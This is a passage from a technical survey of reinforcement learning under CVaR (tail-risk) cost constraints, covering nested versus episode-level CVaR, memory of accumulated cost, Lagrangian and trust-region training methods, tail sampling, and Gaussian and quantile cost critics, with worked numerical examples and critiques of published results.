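The nested version works backwards from the last step, where it replaces the uncertain cost with its CVaR. It adds this number to the cost of the step before, takes the CVaR of the sum, and repeats until it reaches the first step. This makes the agent cautious at every step about what might go wrong next, including at steps it reaches only after something has already gone wrong. Lee and colleagues trace the approach to work by Andrzej Ruszczyński in 2010.

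This caution compounds over successive steps. If a cost of 100 occurs only after two independent mishaps in a row, each with probability 0.1, then one episode in a hundred costs 100, and the episode CVaR at α = 0.1 is 10. The nested CVaR is 100, because the worst tenth of first steps leads to the first mishap, and after it the worst tenth of outcomes costs 100.

The difference becomes large over a long episode. If each of 1,000 steps has an independent 10% chance of costing 1, the worst tenth of episodes cost about 117 on average. The nested CVaR is 1,000, the total if every step incurred its cost. A budget that is reasonable for a whole episode will usually be far too strict for the nested CVaR.

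But the nested CVaR can be lower than the CVaR of the whole episode's cost, so a nested constraint does not guarantee the episode constraint at the same risk level. Suppose left and right turns are equally likely and α = 0.5. An episode costs 6 after a left turn. After a right turn, it costs 10 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing. The left turn has a CVaR of 6 and the right turn a CVaR of 5, so the nested CVaR is 6. The worst half of all episodes includes every episode that costs 10, and the rest of that half cost 6, so the average is 7.

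### Why the agent must remember past cost

Altman showed that an agent with a limit on mean cost can act optimally by looking only at its current state. This is no longer true when the constraint is on the CVaR of the whole episode's cost, as a two-step example shows.

The first step costs 0 or 20 with equal odds. The agent then chooses between "careful", which costs 5 and earns no reward, and "quick", which costs 0 or 16 with equal odds and earns a reward of 1. The risk level is α = 0.5 and the budget is 25. Each policy's four costs in the table are equally likely.

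| Policy | Episode costs | CVaR | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 5, 5, 25, 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Always quick | 0, 16, 20, 36 | 28 | 1 |
| Quick only after 0 | 0, 16, 25, 25 | 25 | 0.5 |
| Quick only after 20 | 5, 5, 20, 36 | 28 | 0.5 |

The worst half always consists of the episodes that began with a cost of 20, because episodes that began with a cost of 0 total at most 16, even with the quick choice. Choosing quick after a first cost of 0 therefore earns reward without affecting the CVaR, while choosing it after a first cost of 20 raises the CVaR above the budget.

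An agent that doesn't know the first cost cannot take advantage of this. If it always chooses quick with the same probability p, its CVaR is 25 + 3p, so it can never choose quick. Its best reward is 0, while an agent that remembers the first cost can earn 0.5.

A remaining-cost constraint does not help the agent at the second step, where the CVaR of quick is 16 whatever the first cost was. At the first step it would correctly reject the always-quick policy, whose CVaR is 28. But the CVaR averages 22 over the two steps, so a rule like that of Yang and colleagues, which compares the average with the budget, would accept this policy.

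The remedy is to add one number to the state. Call it b, the allowance left. It starts at ν, the threshold in the minimisation formula for CVaR, and falls by the cost of each step. If b is negative at the end, the shortfall is the amount by which C exceeds ν. For a fixed ν, the CVaR constraint therefore limits the mean of a final charge that depends only on b. This is an ordinary expected cost, and ordinary reinforcement learning methods can handle it. In the discounted version of Chow and colleagues, the update is

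new b = (b − cost)/γ,

where dividing by γ restates the allowance in terms of the next step's costs.

In the example with ν = 20, b is 20 after a first cost of 0, and neither action's cost can exceed it. After a first cost of 20, b is 0, so the cost of careful exceeds it by 5 and the cost of quick exceeds it by 8 on average. The formula divides this excess by α, so quick adds 6 more to the charge than careful does. If the constraint has weight λ, careful is the better choice once 6λ is more than the reward of 1.

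Chow and colleagues cite Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott for the claim that an optimal policy need depend only on the time, the current state and the accumulated discounted cost. They also say that this policy can be deterministic, which is false for some budgets. In the example, an agent with a budget of 26 can earn 0.67 on average by choosing quick with probability 1/3 after a first cost of 20, while no deterministic policy within that budget earns more than 0.5.

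Memory can raise the return considerably, and in one toy problem it helped more as the constraint moved further into the tail. *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compared the best policies with and without memory in this ten-step problem, with a budget of 15. The agents with memory saw how high the accumulated cost was relative to its usual distribution, instead of the amount itself. With a limit on mean cost, both kinds of policy had a return of 15.00. At α = 0.5, the best return was 12.07 without memory and 14.40 with it. At α = 0.1, it was 9.40 without memory and 13.93 with it.

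### Tracking the risk level instead

Accumulated cost can take any value in a wide range, so an exact method that stores a result for every combination of state and accumulated cost can need a very large table. Many researchers therefore chose to track something more compact, the risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1.

Their starting point is a correct formula. Suppose the next state is s with probability p_s, and that episodes through s make up a share ζ_s of the worst fraction α. These are then the worst αζ_s/p_s of the episodes through s. The CVaR of the whole is

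CVaR_α(C) = max over ζ of Σ ζ_s × CVaR(C given s, at level αζ_s/p_s),

where the shares are non-negative and add up to 1, and no level exceeds 1. For the always-quick policy, the episodes with a first cost of 20 make up the entire worst half. Their share is 1 and their level is 0.5 × 1/0.5 = 1, so the formula takes their plain mean, which is 28.

In another 2015 paper, Chow and other co-authors used this formula to choose a policy as well as evaluate one. Their algorithm works backwards through the episode to find the best action for every state and risk level. It was meant to give optimal policies for all starting risk levels at once, and several later papers built on it. Hau, Delage and colleagues proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that it can give the wrong answer however finely one divides the range of risk levels.

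The counterexample uses rewards instead of costs, so CVaR is the average of the lowest outcomes, and the agent tries to maximize it. The risk level is 0.5. The agent starts in state A or state B with equal probability. In B it receives a reward of 10. In A it can choose a certain reward of 0 or a gamble that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6.

With the sure 0, the worst half of outcomes are all 0, so the CVaR is 0. With the gamble, the worst half consists of the 20% of episodes with an outcome of −50 and another 30% with an outcome of 10, so the CVaR is −14. The best achievable value is therefore 0, but the algorithm computes 4.

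The error comes from the order of the choices. A real agent must choose a policy first, and that policy determines which episodes are the worst. The algorithm lets the agent choose its action in A after learning what share of the worst half comes from A. If the share is large, the agent prefers the gamble because its mean is 40, and if the share is small, it prefers the sure 0. The least favourable share is 0.6, at which both actions are worth 0 in A and the total is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.

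This error is dangerous because it understates the risk. If we turn each reward into a cost by subtracting it from 100, the lowest achievable CVaR is 100, but the algorithm computes 96. With a budget of 98, it would report that a safe policy exists when none does.

Hau and colleagues showed that the formula is still valid for evaluating a fixed policy, which may be why the mistake went unnoticed. A similar method for VaR does find optimal policies. The mistake doesn't affect methods that track accumulated cost or reward, including the one Chow and colleagues use for their constraint.

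Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explained the failure more generally. The computed value is correct only if one can assign risk levels along every path that match both the true worst episodes and the actions the policy takes at those levels. In Hau and colleagues' example, the algorithm takes the sure 0 in A at levels below 0.6 and gambles at levels above it. If the agent takes the sure 0, the worst half of episodes comes entirely from A, so the level there should be 1, but the algorithm gambles at that level. If the agent gambles, the level should be 0.4, but the algorithm takes the sure 0 at that level. When no consistent assignment exists, as here, the computed value is always too favourable.

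They also proved that no algorithm can deliver the promised policy for all risk levels. In a problem with three actions, the best action is different for starting risk levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, yet all three lead to a level of 0.5 in the same state. A deterministic policy that depends only on the state and the current risk level would have to take three different actions there. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest. This is a minor drawback for a CVaR constraint, since the designer has to choose α in advance anyway.

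## Training a policy under a CVaR constraint

The minimisation formula lets gradient methods handle a CVaR constraint. Chow and colleagues use a Lagrangian method, which penalises the agent for breaking the constraint and adjusts the weight of the penalty during training. The main weakness is that only a few episodes in each batch belong to the tail, and much of the later work tries to address this.

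### The Lagrangian and its gradients

Write θ for the policy's adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. In terms of reward and cost, the Lagrangian is

L(θ, ν, λ) = −E[R] + λ × (ν + E[(C − ν)⁺]/α − d).

The bracketed term is the CVaR minimisation formula minus the budget. Training adjusts θ and ν to reduce L, and adjusts the Lagrange multiplier λ, which cannot be negative, to increase it. When the policy is over budget, the bracketed term is positive and λ rises, which gives cost more weight against reward; λ falls when the policy is under budget.

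Each of the three quantities has its own gradient:

- For ν, it is λ × (1 − P(C ≥ ν)/α), which moves ν towards the VaR.
- For λ, it is the bracket itself.
- For θ, it is the average over episodes of G × (−R + λ(C − ν)⁺/α).

G is the sum, over the steps of an episode, of the gradient of the log-probability of the action taken. Moving θ in the direction of G makes that episode's actions more likely. The transition probabilities do not appear in G because they do not depend on θ, so the agent can estimate the gradient without a model of its environment.

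The algorithm replaces these expectations with batch averages:

1. Run N episodes with the current policy and record the reward R and cost C of each.
2. Raise ν if more than a fraction α of the episodes cost ν or more, and lower it if fewer do.
3. Give each episode the score R − λ(C − ν)⁺/α. Change θ to make the actions of episodes with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, in proportion to the score.
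4. Raise λ if the estimated CVaR is over budget, and lower it if the estimate is under budget, but never below zero.
5. Repeat with smaller steps until all three quantities settle. If λ settles at its upper limit, double the limit and continue.

The step sizes shrink at different rates. For example, update k could use a step of 1/k^0.6 for ν, 1/k^0.8 for θ and 1/k for λ. After 10,000 updates, the step for ν is about six times the step for θ and forty times the step for λ.

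ν must move fastest because the bracket overstates the CVaR until ν reaches its minimising value, and λ would rise for no good reason. λ must move slowest because it should respond to what the policy does after adapting to the current price. A faster λ would keep rising while the policy was still adapting, and could leave the agent far too cautious.

### What convergence guarantees

Chow and colleagues proved that the algorithm converges with probability 1 to a locally optimal policy, one where no small change to θ would earn more reward without violating the constraint. They assume finitely many states and actions, a maximum episode length, a policy that varies smoothly with θ, and at least one policy whose CVaR is strictly below the limit.

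This result holds only in the limit. It gives no number of updates after which the constraint is satisfied, and the policies along the way may violate it badly. The local optimum may also be much worse than the best policy. The comparison covers only policies that θ can express. In the episode-based algorithm, these depend on the current state alone, so the algorithm cannot find policies that depend on past cost. Chow and colleagues' actor-critic algorithms, which also learn to predict the remaining cost, add the allowance b to the state. But the convergence proofs for these algorithms assume a special way of sampling states, and Chow and colleagues leave the ordinary case, where the agent follows its policy, to future work.

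### Duality

There may also be no suitable λ. For a given λ, the highest achievable penalised reward, E[R] − λ × (CVaR − d), is never below the best reward available within the constraint. If the two are equal for some λ, there is no duality gap, and solving the Lagrangian problem gives the best constrained reward. With a CVaR constraint on whole episodes, the gap can be large.

Suppose an agent makes one choice per episode. The safe action has no cost and no reward, while the bold action has a cost of 100 and a reward of 1. The constraint is that the CVaR at α = 0.1, which is the average cost over the worst 10% of episodes, must be at most 50. The agent can therefore take the bold action in at most 5% of episodes. At that rate, half of the worst 10% have a cost of 100 and the other half have no cost, so the average is 50. The agent's highest possible expected reward is 0.05 per episode.

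For any λ, always choosing the safe action has a penalised reward of 50λ, and always choosing the bold one has 1 − 50λ. These sum to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more. The Lagrangian bound is therefore 0.5, ten times the true optimum, and no λ makes the 5% policy the best one. That policy is still a local solution at λ = 0.001, where no small change improves on its penalised reward of 0.05, although always choosing the bold action would give 0.95.

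The gap disappears if we fix ν before choosing λ. With ν = 0, the constraint is that 1,000 times the probability of the bold action must be at most 50. This is linear in the probability, and at λ = 0.001 the highest penalised reward is exactly 0.05.

In their 2025 duality theorem for the CVaR of single steps, Lee and colleagues fix ν, choose λ and the policy for that ν, and only then search over ν. They prove that there is no duality gap for a fixed ν if some policy strictly satisfies the constraints. Their "constraint qualification" requires such a policy to exist for every ν in some interval that contains the best one. Under that condition, the partial relaxation is exact. If a neural network can represent any policy to within an error ε, the remaining gap is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

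Lee and colleagues add that work on episode-level CVaR, such as Chow and colleagues', had not shown any meaningful relation between the original problem and its Lagrangian relaxation. The example suggests that the same order of steps could work for episode-level CVaR, since fixing ν and tracking the allowance b also turns the episode constraint into a limit on an expected cost. This would still leave the search over ν, which could have several local optima.

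### The first experiments

Chow and colleagues first tested their algorithms on a problem in which a buyer has 20 steps to make a purchase. At each step, the buyer accepts the current price or pays 0.1 to wait, after which the price doubles with probability 0.65 and otherwise halves. The discounted total is both the cost to minimise and the cost to constrain, with α = 0.05 and a budget of 3.

| Method | Mean cost | CVaR |
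|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no risk limit | 1.18 | 4.46 |
| Policy gradient, CVaR limit | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Actor-critic, no risk limit | 1.11 | 3.33 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR limit | 1.34 | 2.21 |

Both constrained methods stayed within the budget but left much of it unused, and their mean cost was higher. Chow and colleagues attribute the unused budget to local optima and suggest mixing the cautious policy with the unconstrained one until the CVaR reaches 3. They justify this by the convexity of CVaR. A suitable mixture does exist, but not for that reason. Choosing between the policies at random gives a CVaR at or above the weighted average of their CVaRs, as with the robot that flipped a coin. For the policy-gradient pair, the agent could therefore use the unconstrained policy in at most 41% of episodes.

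The numbers are also hard to reconcile with the task description. The opening price is 1, and the purchase price has a "maximum cost threshold" of 5. If 5 is the most a buyer can pay, accepting the opening price beats all four policies on both measures. But under the printed formula, 5 is the least a buyer can pay, so none of the four mean costs is possible.

The second test used an Adobe simulator built from the records of a large company's website. The agent chose among four classes of advertisement over 15 steps and had to maximise clicks while keeping average clicks among the worst 5% of users at 0.12 or more. The policy-gradient method raised that average from 0.037 to 0.126 but lowered mean clicks across all users from 0.396 to 0.287. The actor-critic method raised it from 0 to 0.137 but lowered mean clicks from 0.581 to 0.253.

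Chow and colleagues used 500,000 sample episodes for the first problem and a million for the second. At α = 0.05, the tail contains 25,000 and 50,000 of these episodes, respectively. Running that many episodes is rarely practical on a robot or even in a detailed simulation of one.

### One update with twenty episodes

Suppose a batch has 20 episodes and α = 0.1. Eighteen episodes have costs of at most 10, and the other two have costs of 40 and 60. Those two are the worst tenth, so the estimated CVaR is their mean, 50. The budget is 25, and before the update ν is 30 and λ is 0.1.

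| Episodes | Cost | Excess over ν | Penalty in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10 or less | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

Exactly a tenth of the episodes cost 30 or more, so ν does not change. The CVaR exceeds the budget by 25, so λ rises by 25 times its step size. If the episode that cost 60 earned a reward of 12, its score is −18, and the update makes its actions less likely.

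At most two of the twenty episodes contribute to the cost gradient, and if ν were 40, only the highest-cost one would. The other eighteen still contribute to the reward part of the update, but the cost part treats an episode that cost 0 the same as one that cost 10.

If ν were still at 0, all episodes with a positive cost would contribute, but the CVaR estimate would be too high. If the eighteen lower-cost episodes had an average cost of 5, the formula would give 95 instead of 50, and λ would rise almost three times as fast as it should.

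The number of high-cost episodes can vary widely from batch to batch. If each episode has a 10% chance of costing more than 30, about one in eight batches of 20 episodes contains no such episode. With ν at 30, the policy update from that batch depends on reward alone. About one batch in eight contains four or more. The factor 1/α magnifies this chance variation tenfold. At α = 0.01, a batch of 20 would usually contain no tail episode.

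### Sampling more bad episodes

In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg et al. (2022) studied the same shortage in a related problem, where the agent maximises the average of its lowest rewards, with no separate cost. They proved that sampling directly from the tail would reduce the variance of the gradient to at most α times its usual value if the VaR estimate is accurate. At α = 0.1, the variance would fall by a factor of at least ten.

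Importance sampling draws tail episodes more often and reweights the batch to correct for it. Suppose a tenth of a robot's layouts are dangerous and cause all its tail episodes. A simulator could draw dangerous layouts half the time, giving each of those episodes a weight of 0.2 and each of the others a weight of 1.8. The weighted averages are still unbiased, and a batch of 20 has about ten dangerous episodes instead of two.

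The designer usually does not know which conditions are dangerous, and the dangerous ones may change as the agent learns. Greenberg and colleagues therefore shift the sampling after each batch towards the conditions that produced the worst results. They also draw a fifth of each batch from the original conditions, in case different conditions have become dangerous. This method requires some control over the training conditions, and it does not help with bad results caused by randomness outside those conditions.

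### Soft risk levels

Training on more bad episodes is not enough if the agent never learns from its good ones. In one of Greenberg and colleagues' tests, an agent can reach its goal by a short path or a long one. A guard watches the short path in 20% of episodes and deducts an average of 32 points. The long path is best at α = 0.05. An agent trained with a standard CVaR method took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of these was ever among the worst 5%, so the agent never learned from them. In most updates, the worst episodes all had the same return of −32, so the gradient was zero.

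Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success", and larger batches do not fix it. If the lowest quarter of returns are all equal and α = 0.05, they show that the probability of escaping within a million updates is less than one in ten million for batches of 400. Their bound shrinks further as the batch grows.

One remedy is to start training at a risk level of 1, which uses every episode, and gradually lower it to α over the first 80% of training. This failed on its own because the agent learned the short path. Importance sampling alone also failed. The agent learned the long path only when training used both.

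This problem affects an agent under a cost constraint less, because its reward gradient uses every episode. A soft risk level would also start the agent's training with a limit on the mean cost, which allows larger tail costs than the designer wants.

### Return capping

Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, also maximise the CVaR of reward. They keep every episode but reduce any return above a cap to the cap. They prove that if the cap equals the VaR of the policy with the highest CVaR, any policy with the highest mean capped return also has the highest CVaR. No policy can average more than the highest CVaR over its worst fraction α of episodes, or more than the cap over the rest. The policy with the highest CVaR reaches both limits, so any policy with the same mean capped return must reach them too.

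This is close to the minimisation formula with ν held fixed. The cost version would replace every cost below ν with ν, which adds the same constant to every (C − ν)⁺ and leaves the expected gradient unchanged. However, the training method uses the mild episodes differently. In the batch of 20, the average penalty is 2. Subtracting it from each penalty gives −2 for the eighteen mild episodes, so all twenty episodes now affect the update. But this lowers the mean square of the penalties only from 50 to 46, so any large gain must come from elsewhere, such as a better estimate of how much each step contributed or a better choice of cap.

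The choice of cap affects the result. Nobody knows the best policy's VaR in advance, so Mead and colleagues move the cap gradually towards the current policy's VaR and set a minimum for it. In a harder version of the guarded maze, their method found the best path in all six training runs. A CVaR version of PPO, a widely used training algorithm, found it in two of six, and the standard CVaR method found it in none. But when they set the minimum cap at the theoretically correct value, the agent settled on the risky short path. In a lunar landing task, they first had to train a policy without risk aversion to find a minimum that worked.

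Work on the problem continues, for example in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026).

### CPPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses clipping to discourage large changes to a policy. Once an action's probability has changed by more than a set proportion, changing it further in the same direction brings no additional benefit. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) combines PPO with the Lagrangian gradients and calls the result CPPO.

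CPPO constrains reward returns rather than a separate safety cost. It requires the average of the lowest returns to stay above a threshold, which is intended to make the agent robust to changes in its body or errors in its observations. CPPO clips only the ordinary reward term. The CVaR term has the same unclipped gradient as in Chow and colleagues' algorithm, so CPPO does not bound how much the CVaR can change in one update.

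Ying and colleagues also reset the threshold after each round, to the average of the worst returns from that round, over a larger fraction of episodes than the constraint uses. For example, the worst tenth of episodes might have to do as well on average as the worst fifth did in the previous round. A policy that stays the same will normally violate the constraint, so λ keeps rising until the low returns improve. This may be a good way to raise low returns, and CPPO did earn more reward than PPO on all five simulated robots, but it does not enforce a budget chosen in advance.

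### Trust regions

*TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2023) does not use a slowly adjusted λ. Kim and Oh argue that it makes training unstable, because many early violations can drive λ so high that the agent becomes excessively cautious. At each update, TRC instead solves a small constrained problem to find the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that are close to the current one and have a predicted CVaR within the budget.

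To predict the CVaR, Kim and Oh assume that the discounted cost return is normally distributed. At their risk level of α = 0.125, the CVaR is then the mean plus about 1.65 standard deviations. TRC avoids the shortage of tail episodes by assuming the tail's shape and using every episode to estimate the mean and standard deviation.

They prove an upper bound on this CVaR for any new policy. The bound is the prediction from the current policy's data plus an error term that grows with the largest difference between the two policies in any state. The step from this bound to the actual update involves several approximations:

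1. TRC drops the error term, which would make the steps too small.
2. In its place, TRC limits the average difference between the policies, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
3. TRC replaces the predicted reward and CVaR with straight-line approximations, and the divergence with a quadratic one.
4. If no nearby policy satisfies the approximate constraint, TRC ignores reward for that update and only reduces the predicted CVaR.

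The dropped term can be large. Suppose that γ = 0.99, the policies differ by at most 0.01 in total variation (a measure of the difference between action probabilities), and the new policy's choice of action raises the expected cost by 0.02 in the worst state. The part of the error term that concerns the mean is then about 4, which is more than the whole discounted budget of 2.5. The part that concerns the standard deviation can be larger still, because it is divided by the standard deviation of the new policy's cost. TRC's updates therefore do not guarantee that the constraint holds, even if costs are normally distributed.

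In tests with three simulated robots, TRC had the best combination of reward and violations, and its reported CVaR was always within the limit. But Kim and Oh calculated that CVaR from the mean and variance of the violations, using the same normal-distribution formula as in training, so it does not measure the actual cost of the worst eighth of episodes. Their small test on a real wheeled robot gives more direct evidence. TRC hit no obstacles in ten episodes, while CPO, an earlier trust-region method that limits the mean cost, hit an obstacle in four of ten.

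TRC discards its data after each update. A follow-up, *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (Kim and Oh, 2023), reuses episodes from earlier policies, weighting each action by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that took it. It still estimates the current policy's mean cost and mean square cost from new episodes. The error bound also depends on the distance between the new policy and the old data. The algorithm drops this term too, and takes smaller steps as the policy moves away from the stored episodes.

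The printed proof of this second bound also appears to contain a mistake. It replaces the sum of two standard deviations in a denominator with the CVaR, which is often larger, so the resulting bound may be too low. The mistake does not change the algorithm, which never uses the error term, but it weakens the algorithm's theoretical justification.

Reusing data helped in practice. The new method scored higher than TRC and had fewer violations during training on all the tasks. On one navigation task, increasing the data per update from 2,000 to 10,000 steps cut the total number of training violations from 85,211 to 27,951 but also lowered the final reward from 17.1 to 14.6. Kim and Oh also compared α = 0.125 with α = 1, which limits only the mean cost. The stricter constraint led to fewer violations on three of the five simulated tasks and about the same number on the other two.

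## Learned cost estimates and costs with several modes

The basic algorithm of Chow and colleagues runs whole episodes and estimates CVaR from the few with the highest costs. A cost critic instead estimates the distribution of the cost still to come for any state and action, and the CVaR of that distribution guides the policy. The estimate then also depends on which distribution shapes the critic can represent and how well training fits them. A critic that assumes a bell curve has difficulty with costs that gather in separate clusters, or modes.

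### Learning from single steps

A critic learns by comparing its prediction at one step with what happens next. Suppose it predicts a remaining cost of 10, the robot then incurs a cost of 1, and the critic predicts 12 from the new state. Without discounting, the cost and the new prediction add up to 13, so training moves the old prediction from 10 towards this target of 13. No episode has to finish first, and the agent can store its steps and learn from them many times. For the mean remaining cost Q, the rule is

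Q(s, a) = c + γ E[Q(s′, a′)],

where c is the cost of the current step, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action.

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, extended this from the mean to the CVaR. Their algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a policy from stored steps and encourages it to keep its actions varied. Apart from that encouragement, the policy favours actions with a high value of

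predicted reward − λ × predicted CVaR.

The critic is a smooth function of the action, so the policy can follow the gradient of the predicted CVaR directly, even if the current batch contains no tail episode. But the critic must have been trained on bad outcomes at some point to predict them.

### The Gaussian critic

The 2021 version of WCSAC learns a mean and a variance and treats the remaining cost as normally distributed. If we write Q′ and V′ for the critic's values at the next step, the variance recursion is

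V(s, a) = c² + 2γc E[Q′] + γ² E[V′] + γ² E[(Q′)²] − Q(s, a)².

Most of this cancels when we substitute the recursion for Q, provided the state and action determine the cost of the step:

V(s, a) = γ² × (E[V′] + Var[Q′]).

The first term in the bracket is the uncertainty that will remain after the next step. The second is the uncertainty about where the next step will lead. The CVaR then comes from a formula:

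CVaR = Q + √V × φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α,

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The multiplier on the standard deviation is 1.755 at α = 0.1 and 0.80 at α = 0.5. At α = 1 it is zero, and the critic gives the ordinary mean.

Yang and colleagues chose this formula because estimating CVaR by sampling takes a lot of computation when episodes are long. Kim and Oh gave much the same reason for their own assumption of a normal distribution.

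The way the critic learns its variance may introduce another error. The training loss is the squared difference between the predicted and target standard deviations. Suppose the next step will reveal whether an episode costs 25, with probability 0.1, or nothing. The mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 7.5. If the critic trains on one sampled next step at a time, its variance target is 25² − 2.5² = 618.75 in a tenth of cases and −6.25 in the others. These targets average 56.25, the correct variance. But the negative targets have no real square root, so the program has to replace them with something close to zero. The loss then averages the square roots instead of the variances, and the critic would learn a standard deviation of about 2.5, a third of the true value.

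### The quantile critic

In their 2022 paper, Yang and colleagues added a second version of WCSAC with a quantile critic. Its network takes a level u between 0 and 1, along with the state and action, and outputs a cost q that a fraction u of outcomes should not exceed. For a target y, the quantile regression loss is

- u × (y − q) if y is at least q,
- (1 − u) × (q − y) if y is below q.

At u = 0.9, an underestimate adds nine times as much loss as an overestimate of the same size. Raising q slightly reduces the loss by 0.9 per unit for each target above q and increases it by 0.1 per unit for each target below. These effects balance when one target in ten lies above q, which makes q the 0.9-quantile. This holds for any distribution shape, so the critic can represent any number of modes.

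The targets again come from the next step:

y = c + γ × q(s′, a′, u′),

with a new level u′ drawn at random between 0 and 1. Over many draws, the targets follow the whole predicted distribution of remaining cost, including any separate clusters. To get the CVaR, the critic averages its outputs over random levels between 1 − α and 1.

Other quantile critics use a fixed set of levels. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) does this and discards the lowest cost quantiles to make the critic more cautious. With 32 evenly spaced levels, only three are above 0.9, which becomes a problem when costs are rare. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) uses fixed levels to predict the ordinary task cost, but estimates the CVaR of safety violations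 by placing a small bell curve on each observed violation cost and adding the curves, which also allows several modes.

Quantile critics make errors too. To ease training, most of them use a quadratic loss for errors smaller than a threshold κ, and Yang and colleagues warn that this may bias the learned distribution. We can calculate the bias in a simple case. If κ is 1, as in their robot tests, and a tenth of outcomes cost 25 while the rest cost nothing, the best-fitting quantiles give a CVaR of 24.5 at α = 0.1. This error of about 0.5 is harmless when the cost is 25, but it stays the same when the cost is 2.5, and discounting had reduced the budget in those tests from 25 to about 2.5.

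Errors in the quantiles also matter more when α is small. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* shows that if the root-mean-square error over all quantiles is δ, the error in the CVaR is at most δ/√α, or about 3.2δ at α = 0.1. The bound covers the case where all the error is in the tail. One could lower the budget by this amount to be safe, but the paper argues that this is unnecessary because the training loss soon becomes small. A small loss is weak evidence that the CVaR is accurate, because the loss compares the critic with targets built from its own predictions, and a critic can fit those targets closely even if its training data contain no rare accidents.

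### Two-valued costs and the normal formula

Even with exactly the right mean and variance, the Gaussian critic can be badly wrong. Here it is on the one-in-ten and one-in-a-hundred policies from earlier, ignoring discounting:

| Cost | α | Mean | Standard deviation | Gaussian estimate | True CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 in one episode in ten | 0.1 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 15.7 | 25 |
| 250 in one in a hundred | 0.1 | 2.5 | 24.9 | 46.2 | 25 |
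| 250 in one in a hundred | 0.01 | 2.5 | 24.9 | 68.8 | 250 |

The estimate is too low for the one-in-ten policy because a normal distribution spreads its variation evenly on both sides of the mean, while this policy's high costs all fall in the worst tenth of episodes. With these numbers, the normal distribution would give 37% of episodes a negative cost.

For the one-in-a-hundred policy, the estimate is too high at α = 0.1. The single large cost produces a large standard deviation, and the worst tenth of a normal distribution with that standard deviation lies entirely above 34. But nine-tenths of the episodes in the policy's actual worst tenth cost nothing. At α = 0.01, the tail contains no zero-cost episodes to lower the true average, and the estimate is far too low.

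With a budget of 25, the Gaussian critic would therefore accept a policy whose cost is 39 in a tenth of its episodes. It would reject the one-in-a-hundred policy, which satisfies the constraint. A designer might not mind the second mistake, because the Gaussian critic at least distinguishes the two policies, though only as a side effect of variance depending on the square of the cost.

How large can the underestimate be? *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) uses a description of CVaR that helps to answer this. CVaR is the highest weighted average cost that one can get with weights between 0 and 1/α whose own average is 1. The variance of such weights is at most 1/α − 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, CVaR cannot exceed the mean by more than the standard deviation of the weights times the standard deviation of the cost, so

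CVaR ≤ mean + standard deviation × √((1 − α)/α).

At α = 0.1 this multiplier is 3, compared with 1.755 in the Gaussian formula. The one-in-ten policy attains the bound, since 2.5 + 3 × 7.5 = 25. At α = 0.01 the multiplier is 9.95, compared with 2.67 for the Gaussian, and the one-in-a-hundred policy attains the bound. A critic that used the larger multiplier would never underestimate CVaR if its mean and variance were right, but at α = 0.1 it would estimate the one-in-a-hundred policy's CVaR as 77, three times the true value. Tangri and Calliess use the same multiplier for their VaR constraint.

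Researchers often use the normal formula despite knowing its weakness with multimodal and heavy-tailed costs. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that the expected cost can fail to ensure safety when costs are multimodal or heavy-tailed, but still models them with a normal distribution. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) still include a Gaussian WCSAC among their comparisons. In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) say that their normal approximation can miss several modes or heavy tails, though it describes disagreement among five critics rather than the spread of the costs.

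### Fewer failures, same CVaR

A perfect critic would not solve every problem with two-valued costs. If a failure costs M and happens with probability p, then

CVaR = M × min(1, p/α).

Once the probability of failure exceeds α, failures make up the whole tail, so CVaR stays at M even if failure becomes more likely. The table shows this for M = 100 and α = 0.1.

| Failure probability | Mean cost | True CVaR | Gaussian estimate |
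|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 75% | 75 | 100 | 151 |
| 50% | 50 | 100 | 138 |
| 25% | 25 | 100 | 101 |
| 11% | 11 | 100 | 66 |
| 5% | 5 | 50 | 43 |
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 18 |

An agent that reduces its failure rate from 50% to 11% removes 78% of the harm without changing its CVaR. With a budget of 25, which allows failures in at most 2.5% of episodes, the constraint correctly rejects both policies. But CVaR provides no training signal that favors the 11% failure rate over the 50% one.

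In the Lagrangian method, the penalty for an episode is λ(C − ν)⁺/α, and ν moves towards the VaR, which is 100 whenever more than a tenth of episodes fail. No episode costs more than 100, so once ν reaches 100, the penalty is zero for every episode, including the failures. λ keeps rising because the CVaR is over budget, but the penalty stays at zero. The policy then learns from reward alone, and if risky actions earn more reward, failures become more common.

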